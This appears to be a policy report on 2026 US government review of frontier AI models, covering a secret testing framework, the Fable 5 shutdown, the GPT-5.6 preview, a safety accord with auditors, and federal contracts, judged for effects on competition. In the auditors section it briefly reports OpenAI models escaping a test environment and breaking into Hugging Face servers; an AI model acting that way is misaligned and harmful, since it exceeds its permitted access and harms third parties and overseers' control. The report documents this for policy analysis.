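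The table also includes two later arrangements. White House staff previewed the secret framework for companies on August 4, and six companies signed a safety accord in September. The list of who attended the preview comes mainly from anonymous sources in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and may be incomplete.

| Developer | CAISI testing | UK AISI access | US framework, August 2026 | White House Accord, September 29, 2026 |
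|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Since 2024 | Yes, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Commented on the draft and attended the preview | Signed |
| Anthropic | Since 2024 | Yes, but not before the launch of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 | Commented on the draft and attended the preview | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Agreement announced May 5, 2026 | Yes | Google commented on the draft | Google signed |
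| Microsoft | Agreement announced May 5, 2026 | Agreement announced | Attended the preview | Did not sign |
| xAI | Agreement announced May 5, 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Its parent company, SpaceX, signed |
| Meta | No agreement announced by May 5, 2026 | Unconfirmed | Attended the preview | Signed |
| Nvidia | No agreement announced by May 5, 2026 | Unconfirmed | Attended the preview | Signed |

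Every company in the table is a large American firm or part of one. CAISI's five partners include no small start-up, no foreign-owned developer and no specialist in open-weight models. France's Mistral is missing, as are China's DeepSeek and Z.ai, although CAISI could download the two Chinese companies' models and test them without an agreement. An agreement allows a developer to hear about defects before launch rather than after customers have the product. The list doesn't show whether CAISI has ever turned down a small developer that asked for an agreement.

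CAISI had announced no testing agreement with Meta or Nvidia by May, yet both companies attended the August preview and signed the accord. A company's size and contacts in Washington seem to explain its access to the rules at least as well as a history of government tests does.

### The secret framework

Executive Order 14409 directed officials to write, by August 1, a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete and the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. The official would not describe the framework's contents and said that officials were not going to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The order classifies the benchmark and the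 threshold but not the framework, and the official did not claim that the framework was classified.

White House staff went through the text with companies the next day. Forlini's sources listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". A month later, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. Both accounts could be true if a few small firms attended and most did not. The administration has declined to name the participants, so outsiders cannot check. Uninvited companies learned nothing about the contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

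Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relied on people briefed by officials. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Several officials, rather than a single office, review each model. During the review, they keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials also encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

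The framework does not cover open models, and the text says that nothing in it restricts them after release. The same sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. This matters for the argument about competition because most of the companies that officials excluded from the discussions would have nothing to submit.

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued them on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the process for granting access to models, but expressly not for the classified benchmark or threshold.

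The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents. Officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the government's letter of October 30. One record is a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Most of the others are messages to AI laboratories about trusted partners.

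The government withheld the framework partly under the Act's first exemption, which protects only properly classified information. This seems inconsistent with the official's remarks in August. Officials may have classified the document later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by November 6, and the leaks to Axios remained the fullest public account of the rules.

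### The argument that secrecy favours large developers

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to President Trump on September 9, urging him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and could "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs".

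The letter gives no example of a company that lost a customer or an investor. Two sworn statements in the Protect Democracy case come closer to giving one. Tom Chavez is a founder of super{set}, a firm that creates and invests in start-ups. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, Chavez (2026) wrote that secret rules structurally favour incumbents, because established participants know what the framework contains, while young companies have no government-relations staff to find out. Chavez added that published rules can create business for start-ups that sell help with complying, but that nobody can build a product to meet a requirement they can't read.

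*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026) describes the problem from the perspective of a small company that makes legal software using other firms' models. After losing access to one of those models for 18 days in June, the company had to consider moving engineers from product development to backup systems. Whether the move would be prudent or wasteful depends largely on what the framework allows the government to do. Rothrock warns of a "two-tier market" in which only insiders know the rules.

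Both witnesses have direct experience, but they wrote in support of one side in a lawsuit, and neither identified a company that secrecy had prevented from starting. Chavez's firm was about to finance two new AI companies. Both witnesses also run businesses that buy access to advanced models, so their evidence concerns the risk of losing a supplier more than the difficulty of competing with OpenAI or Google. That risk might help some newcomers. One of the backups Rothrock considered was running models on the company's own hardware, which would bring business to the open-weight developers that the framework does not cover.

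### What a secret threshold costs an outsider

A developer that doesn't know the threshold has to guess whether to plan its launch around a government review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer must book $3 million of advertising and computing capacity a month before launch. If its model turns out to be covered and it joins the framework, the launch slips and it loses the booking. If it instead schedules a month's delay as a precaution and the model is not covered, it gives up $2 million of profit unnecessarily.

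With a probability p that the model is covered, the cheaper choice has an expected cost, in millions of dollars, of

min[3p, 2(1 − p)]

A developer that knows the threshold avoids this cost, so the formula also gives the value of knowing it. That value is $30,000 at p = 0.01, peaks at $1.2 million at p = 0.4, and falls to $20,000 at p = 0.99. Secrecy therefore costs little to a start-up whose model is far below the threshold or to a leading developer that is sure to be above it. It costs the most to developers approaching the frontier, which are also the most likely to challenge the incumbents.

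Even with a secret threshold, most of this disadvantage would disappear if officials quickly told any developer who asked whether its model qualified. Firms already in contact with the government may get faster answers, and they have had more practice dealing with officials. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave the government early access to a model the same month. No published figures show how long a developer without such contact would wait.

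### Reasons to keep the tests secret

Publishing a test would let developers prepare for the questions, and it could also show attackers which abilities the government doesn't check. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* calls the danger from adversaries the strongest argument available to the administration, and notes that the coalition's letter does not address it. The article also gives the main reply, which is that the government can publish who conducts a review and on what timetable without publishing the test's contents.

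That reply is persuasive for the framework but weak for the benchmark, because a list of confidentiality terms would be of little use to a hacker, but a list of test problems might help. Selective disclosure also does little to prevent gaming, since the developers with the most reason to game a test are the ones that take it. If officials share the threshold with only some developers, the public loses transparency and those developers can still aim just below it.

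Another defence of the scheme is that it places no burden on developers whose models fall below the threshold. They don't have to wait up to 30 days or build secure facilities for government reviewers. This fits the economic model in which lighter scrutiny helps newcomers catch up, but the advantage lasts only until their models reach the threshold. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". If so, a growing company would face something close to a licensing requirement just as it began to threaten the leaders.

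Governments also publish tools that make testing cheaper for everyone. UK AISI's Inspect, for example, is free software for building and running tests of AI models. A small developer can use it without an agreement or a contact in government, but can't learn from it where a classified American threshold lies.

Other safety regimes show that the government could keep less of its testing secret. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which combine published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually review. The comparison supports publishing the testing procedure, though it is imperfect because a published drug-trial standard doesn't help anyone attack a computer network.

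### The White House Accord and its auditors

On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

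The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing the date. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies therefore have to choose auditors before they have settled the standards, which makes it hard to judge whether an auditor is suitable.

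It is still unclear who may qualify. An accounting firm would know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but might not be able to tell whether a model can evade monitoring. A specialist laboratory would have the opposite strengths. Protect Democracy's complaint describes an example of specialist work. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They examined about 1,300 records of the models' activity and published their analysis within roughly six weeks of the incident.

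This shows that private evaluators can publish detailed and unflattering findings about a company that invited them. It is only one case, though, and the break-in was too prominent for OpenAI to keep quiet. A company has more control over a routine audit because it chooses the auditors and presumably pays them. Under those conditions, auditors may compete by being lenient.

The accord could also affect competition among auditors. Six very large clients are hiring in the same month, and few organisations have experience with their unreleased models. The auditors they choose will learn how each company's systems work, which will make them hard to replace. If the government later required audits, these auditors could have an early advantage in getting accredited that competitors would struggle to overcome. Among developers, the accord initially favours smaller rivals, because only the six signatories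 have promised to pay for audits. Those rivals would lose this advantage if customers began to expect audits from every developer.

### A proposal for independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to the American scheme. According to the paper, the director of the NSA both helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Defense Department would therefore appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors, though government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

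Unlike auditors that developers hire, the research centres don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess, because their contracts restrict outside work. But they are less independent of the government. The Defense Department funds them and also contains the NSA, so a centre that challenged the NSA's judgement would be challenging part of its own sponsor.

It also concedes that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but calls this manageable because the centres already have government contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That addresses the burden on the government more than the burden on developers. A start-up may have nothing else to sell during a longer review, while a large company can keep selling its existing models.

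Publishing criteria for trusted partners seems the easier improvement. A hospital network or small security company could see whether it qualified, and could object if officials chose a less suitable competitor. Criteria based on function would reveal little about the classified test. They would help new developers less, because those developers still wouldn't know the threshold or how to get a timely answer from the government. Letting any developer apply to one of the research centres for a publicly funded assessment would address that problem more directly.

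## Releases that the US government restricted in 2026

In June 2026 US officials restricted the newest models of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that had worked with government testers the longest. Officials had not yet finished the framework that Executive Order 14409 called for, so they dealt with each company separately. The two cases give some evidence of who gains and loses when officials control access to a model.

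### The Fable 5 shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of partners that use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a method that broadly defeated them.

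At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, an analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

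Amazon, a partner of Anthropic and one of its biggest investors, had reported a weakness in Fable's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report.

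If Anthropic was right, the order removed one company's product while rivals kept selling products with the same ability. In a June 18 letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had judged all models by the same standard. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives the best argument for the order. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so evidence that people could easily bypass them might justify intervention. Even if the reported weakness was minor, it may have given officials a reason to look for worse ones. That would be a stronger reason for a pause than for leaving rival models alone.

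Officials eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let named organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, he lifted the controls on Fable 5, and customers regained access the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

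According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported weakness in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to major new models, staff to work beside its testers, and computing power for its tests and research. These commitments should improve testing, but a small developer would struggle to match them if officials came to expect the same from everyone.

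### What the testing agreement was worth

Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI, which is part of the department that ordered the shutdown. The agreement did not prevent the order, give Anthropic a notice period or entitle it to see the evidence first. This is evidence against the simplest version of the entrenchment worry, that the testers' early partners get official protection.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". It seems odd that the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had banned the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI does the department's assessments. CAISI may have changed its mind once it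 saw the new safeguard, or Lutnick may have been worried mainly about who could use the model, which strong safeguards don't settle. Neither explanation suggests that a good test result reliably keeps a product on the market.

The agreement might still have shortened the shutdown, because CAISI's staff already knew the company and its models. Nobody can compare Anthropic's 18 days with the wait of a similar developer that had no agreement. Anthropic was also an unusual partner because it was in court with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk in March. A tested firm with better political relations might have avoided the order.

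### Measuring the cost to Anthropic

Share prices would normally show the effect of such an order most quickly, but Anthropic was still a private company in June. Amazon's shares are a poor substitute. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and owed more than half of its record profits in the previous quarter to that stake. Amazon also sells competing models, so the order could reduce the value of its investment while helping its own sales. Shares in SpaceX, which owns xAI, began trading on June 12, the day of the order, so nobody could separate the order's effect on their price from excitement about the listing.

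FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, had predicted Anthropic's stock-market value before the order and repeated the exercise on June 18 and again after the order ended. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives these figures:

| Forecast | Before the order | June 18 | After the order ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central date for the share sale | December 20, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | November 2026 |
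| Late end of the range | May 2027 | April 2028 | 2027 |
| Central market value 90 days after the sale | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Low end of the range | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |

The central value rose because SpaceX's high share price made the whole sector look more valuable. The order's effect appeared at the low end of the range, which fell by 16% and then recovered about three quarters of the loss. FutureSearch reasoned that the order did not affect Anthropic's older Opus and Sonnet models, which customers used for much of their programming work. It expected some damage to last because investors now knew that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product.

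These numbers are one firm's judgements, and no investor had to bet money on them. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had forecast in June. That is consistent with a small effect, but a single date isn't enough to tell whether there had been a real risk of a long delay.

Revenue is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers disappointing by the company's own standards. These figures imply second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. If Fable would have added 10% to daily sales, and nobody bought another Anthropic model instead, eighteen days without it would have cost about $230 million, or 2% of second-quarter revenue. A loss of this size would be very hard to detect in the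 accounts of a company growing so fast.

The shutdown also fell almost entirely in the second quarter, so sales lost during it can't explain the slower third quarter. Some customers might have left for good, but Mowshowitz points to other causes, including unpopular Opus models, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's terms for keeping Fable users' data. Anthropic had introduced those terms before the order to help it investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and had acknowledged that they carried "real costs" with customers. This voluntary safety measure may have lost Anthropic more business than the shutdown did.

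In the filing for its share sale, made public on October 26, Anthropic warns investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that customers could delay or abandon purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon usually reserves its supply-chain label for foreign adversaries, so Anthropic's American rivals do not share this risk. The warning does not measure a loss, and companies list possible harms in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The dispute is also about military use of AI, not a model test.

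Anthropic could absorb the shutdown because it had other models to sell throughout and, by Mowshowitz's count, $131 billion on hand when it filed. A start-up with one model and a few months of cash might not survive the same order. If orders like this became common, they could therefore strengthen large developers as a group, even when they target one of them.

### Who lost access, and who might have gained

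Many of the people who lost access to Fable 5 used it for cyber defence. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that companies use the same models to find flaws in their own code, so removing them hurts defenders as well as attackers. The restriction also affected small firms that build on someone else's model, such as the legal-software company that considered moving engineers to backup systems.

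No published sales figures show that rivals gained from the product's absence, although some gain would be expected. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5 but faced its own restriction two weeks later. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, expected that foreign customers might gradually switch to suppliers in their own countries. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat both on at least one benchmark, according to Quartz (2026). Moonshot must have done most of the work on that model before June, so its quality is weak evidence of the order's effect, and customers' later choices would be better evidence.

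### The GPT-5.6 preview

On June 25, while Anthropic's models were still offline, news emerged that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave about 20 companies a preview of all three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Customers who wanted an inexpensive model, such as Luna at a fifth of Sol's price, had to wait along with those who wanted the most powerful one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own safety policy. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as the quickest path to a wide release, but said that such a process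 should not become "the long-term default".

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

Between June 26 and July 1, ordinary customers could buy neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's newest flagship model. Anthropic then had Fable 5 back on sale for eight days before OpenAI's general launch. The effects of the two restrictions on competition between these leading companies partly cancelled out. The clearest beneficiaries were the 20 or so companies that could use GPT-5.6 while their competitors waited. Amazon's Bedrock platform was one of the routes to the GPT-5.6 preview, according to Quartz (2026). That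 gave Amazon some business from a restricted launch, but it isn't evidence that Amazon reported the weakness in Fable for commercial reasons.

OpenAI may also have gained experience with the review process. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials and expected the next release to go "much smoother", because it now understood the process. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, notes that Altman did not describe the changes. If Altman was right about the next release, developers that have already been through a review have an advantage over newcomers. This would be a form of accreditation lock-in, although the lasting advantage would be knowledge of how to deal with officials rather than a formal accreditation.

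### Choosing trusted partners in practice

Before June, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves decided who got early access to their most sensitive models. Quartz reported that large companies were among the most common recipients, so access was already unequal before the government began choosing who received it.

Officials had a large say in both June lists. For Mythos 5, Lutnick approved roughly 100 organisations by name. Anthropic described them as American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", DW reported. Anthropic had recently extended the Mythos programme to about 150 more organisations, so some earlier partners presumably still lacked access. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

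Accounts differ on how much control the government had over which customers received GPT-5.6. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later described a looser process, in which it shared names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI could still have favoured its best customers if officials only commented, but if they held a veto, a company might have needed political connections as well as a contract with OpenAI.

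On July 17, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was permanently taking over decisions about who gets access to frontier AI. According to Constantin's (2026) summary in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, a new programme called Gold Eagle would require developers to get government approval before giving partners early access. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

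The August framework did not clear this up for outsiders. Fortune (2026) reported that the list of trusted partners would stay private, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* added that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. Choosing organisations that protect power grids or hospitals is easy to defend on security grounds, but choosing firms that sell security services raises more concern about competition, because an approved firm can find its clients' flaws with a tool that its competitors can't buy. With the list of partners, researchers could look for this effect by comparing new contracts at approved security firms with those at similar firms that officials left out.

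Later releases provide little further evidence of government restrictions. OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), but a developer may stage a launch for its own reasons, so this doesn't show that officials asked for it. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to approved partners the same month, as it had with earlier Mythos models. By early December, the government appears not to have issued another order like the one against Fable 5. Officials may have stopped intervening, or developers may now agree on terms with them before announcing a product. The framework's secrecy makes it hard to tell which.

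### Licensing in practice

Critics argue that these interventions amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, called the regime "informal" and said it lacked consistent rules. The Center for American Progress adds that a president could hold back one company's model while approving that of a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested, but it gives no example of this happening.

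The administration denies that companies need government permission to release AI models. After the reports about GPT-5.6, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to the clause in the June executive order that rules out mandatory licensing. The official added that testing and meetings with government experts were voluntary.

That reply doesn't fit the Fable case. An export control is a licence requirement, and Lutnick wrote explicitly in his letter of June 26 that Anthropic would no longer need a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the listed organisations. When the controls ended, he wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Officials can fairly say that they used an old power over exports and created no general duty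 to seek approval, but the result for Anthropic's customers was the same.

The reply is stronger for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI received a request and could legally have refused. But it had just watched the government shut down a rival's model. A developer in that position will accept a delay if

cost of the delay < q × cost of a shutdown

where q is the chance that a refusal leads to a shutdown. OpenAI waited 13 days for its general launch, and Anthropic's customers lost Fable for about 19. If each day of either costs the same, OpenAI should accept whenever q exceeds 68%. But a shutdown after launch probably costs more per day, because customers have already built the model into their work. If it costs three times as much, the threshold falls to 23%. Income from the 20 preview customers would lower it further. A request can therefore work much like an order even when officials would probably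 not punish a refusal.

Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July. When asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global. On this evidence, "licensing in practice" is a reasonable description of June and July 2026, but it is less certain for the months since. A case in which a developer refused a request, launched anyway and suffered no consequences would be good evidence for the administration's view, but no such case is public.

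### The Atlantic Council's proposed limits

The Atlantic Council recommends three main limits on orders against models that are already on sale. The government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, including the notice period and how to appeal. Officials would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to committees in both chambers of Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

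Published criteria would help competition most, for the same reasons as a published framework. Officials could state how serious a weakness must be before they restrict a release, and whether they will first ask the developer to fix it, without revealing anything useful to attackers.

A written finding would have given Anthropic something to contest. It would protect rivals and customers better if it also had to state whether similar models remained on sale, which is what the four House members asked. The requirement of ongoing harm seems too strict, though, because officials who learned that a model could help attack a power grid would have to wait until somebody used it that way. Requiring evidence that serious harm is likely would let them act earlier.

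The expiry date would limit longer disputes, in which a developer might accept almost any terms to get its product back. It would not have helped in the Fable case, which prompted it, because that order lasted 18 days. Even 30 days could be too long for a start-up. An initial limit of 10 or 14 days would give officials time to test a repair and put more pressure on them to justify the order.

The proposals also leave a gap, because they apply to orders and OpenAI never received one for GPT-5.6. If formal orders required findings, notice to Congress and an expiry date, officials would have more reason to make private requests instead. Congress could close the gap by requiring officials to record any request to delay or limit a release, and to publish the record after the launch.

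The Atlantic Council would also let BIS restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI, so a political decision to restrict a company's product would first need support from technical staff. However, CAISI lacks money and a confirmed director, and officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety. Developers might also share less with CAISI if its findings could take their products off the market. The Atlantic Council recognises this risk and suggests that the threshold for a review should not depend on what firms volunteer.

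## Testing agreements and government contracts

Federal contracts in 2025 and 2026 don't follow the pattern we would expect if testing agreements helped firms win government work. Firms without agreements won major awards, and the Pentagon cut off one of the two developers whose models the government had tested the longest.

### Which came first, the agreement or the contract

Most of the big federal deals for advanced AI came after CAISI's first two testing agreements, which MeriTalk dates to August 2024, and before the next three, in May 2026. The table lists the agreements alongside the awards the Pentagon announced in 2025 and the cheap offers developers made through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies.

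| Developer | CAISI agreement | Pentagon AI award, 2025 | Offer through GSA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024 | June, up to $200 million | August, $1 per agency |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | July, up to $200 million | August, $1 per agency |
| Google | May 2026 | July, up to $200 million | August, 47 cents per agency |
| xAI | May 2026 | July, up to $200 million | September, 42 cents per agency |
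| Microsoft | May 2026 | Not in this group | September, its Copilot assistant free to some users for up to a year |
| Meta | None announced by May 2026 | Not in this group | September, its free Llama models |

Google and xAI won their Pentagon awards almost ten months before CAISI announced testing agreements with them, so an agreement was clearly not a condition of winning. The Pentagon set the same spending ceiling for them as for the two firms that already had agreements, though one firm may have earned far more than another within that ceiling.

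The GSA deals are weaker evidence of any advantage from testing agreements, because developers were charging almost nothing for their products to get into federal offices. They do show that firms could get in without such agreements. Contracts may also lead to tests. Google, Microsoft and xAI were all already selling to the government when they signed with CAISI, and had reasons to stay on good terms with it.

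Other approvals probably mattered more to the buyers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes the approvals the company received before its 2025 award. Pentagon staff vetted it for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects, and its Claude models received a high-level federal approval for cloud services. The Pentagon and cloud providers also run their own security tests and evaluations of each new Claude model before operational use. A buyer that does all this has little need to treat a CAISI agreement as a sign of quality.

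In 2026 the Pentagon agreed with eight vendors to bring AI onto its classified networks, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. CAISI had five announced partners in May, and one of them was Anthropic, which the Pentagon was removing from its systems. So presumably at least four of the eight vendors had no announced testing agreement then. Some of them may sell chips or cloud services, in which case CAISI would have had no model of theirs to test.

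### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

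At a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave the company three days to accept the wording. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, noticed that he was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

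Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. That day, GSA suspended Anthropic's models from USAi, its platform where agencies try out AI tools. The State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Treasury and others cut off access within a week. Hegseth signed a formal designation on March 3.

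OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Both companies had held CAISI agreements since the same month, so the agreements can't explain why one gained Pentagon business and the other lost it. The obvious explanation is the contract wording.

The Pentagon's stated reasons had little to do with test results. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the four-page justification, argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained about the company's "increasingly hostile" behaviour in the press. Pre-deployment tests could have provided evidence about hidden biases or altered behaviour. Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's record about its ability to test each model, or about why such tests would be insufficient. The government later conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

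The agreement therefore gave Anthropic no visible protection from another department. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has since taken a different view from the Pentagon, even though it ordered the Fable 5 shutdown in June. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic". Michael replied a day later that the company remained a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

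Having a product that agencies wanted seems to have helped Anthropic more than its testing agreement did. According to news reports in the court record, the NSA and NASA started using Mythos around April, weeks after the president told all agencies to stop using the company's products.

### What Anthropic lost

By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Roytburg reported. This is evidence that accreditation doesn't strongly lock the government into a supplier. Anthropic had clearances, an approved product and users throughout the department, yet the Pentagon moved most of its AI work to other models in under four months. The Pentagon hasn't published what the change cost, and the remaining work may have been harder to move. The replacements seem to have come mainly from other large suppliers, so small developers may not have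 gained anything.

The direct loss was small relative to Anthropic's size. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Its Pentagon award was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That is 0.15% of the roughly $67 billion a year Anthropic takes in at its third-quarter 2026 pace. A procurement advantage of this size wouldn't entrench a leading developer. It could matter a great deal to a start-up with $50 million in revenue, but none of CAISI's partners is that small.

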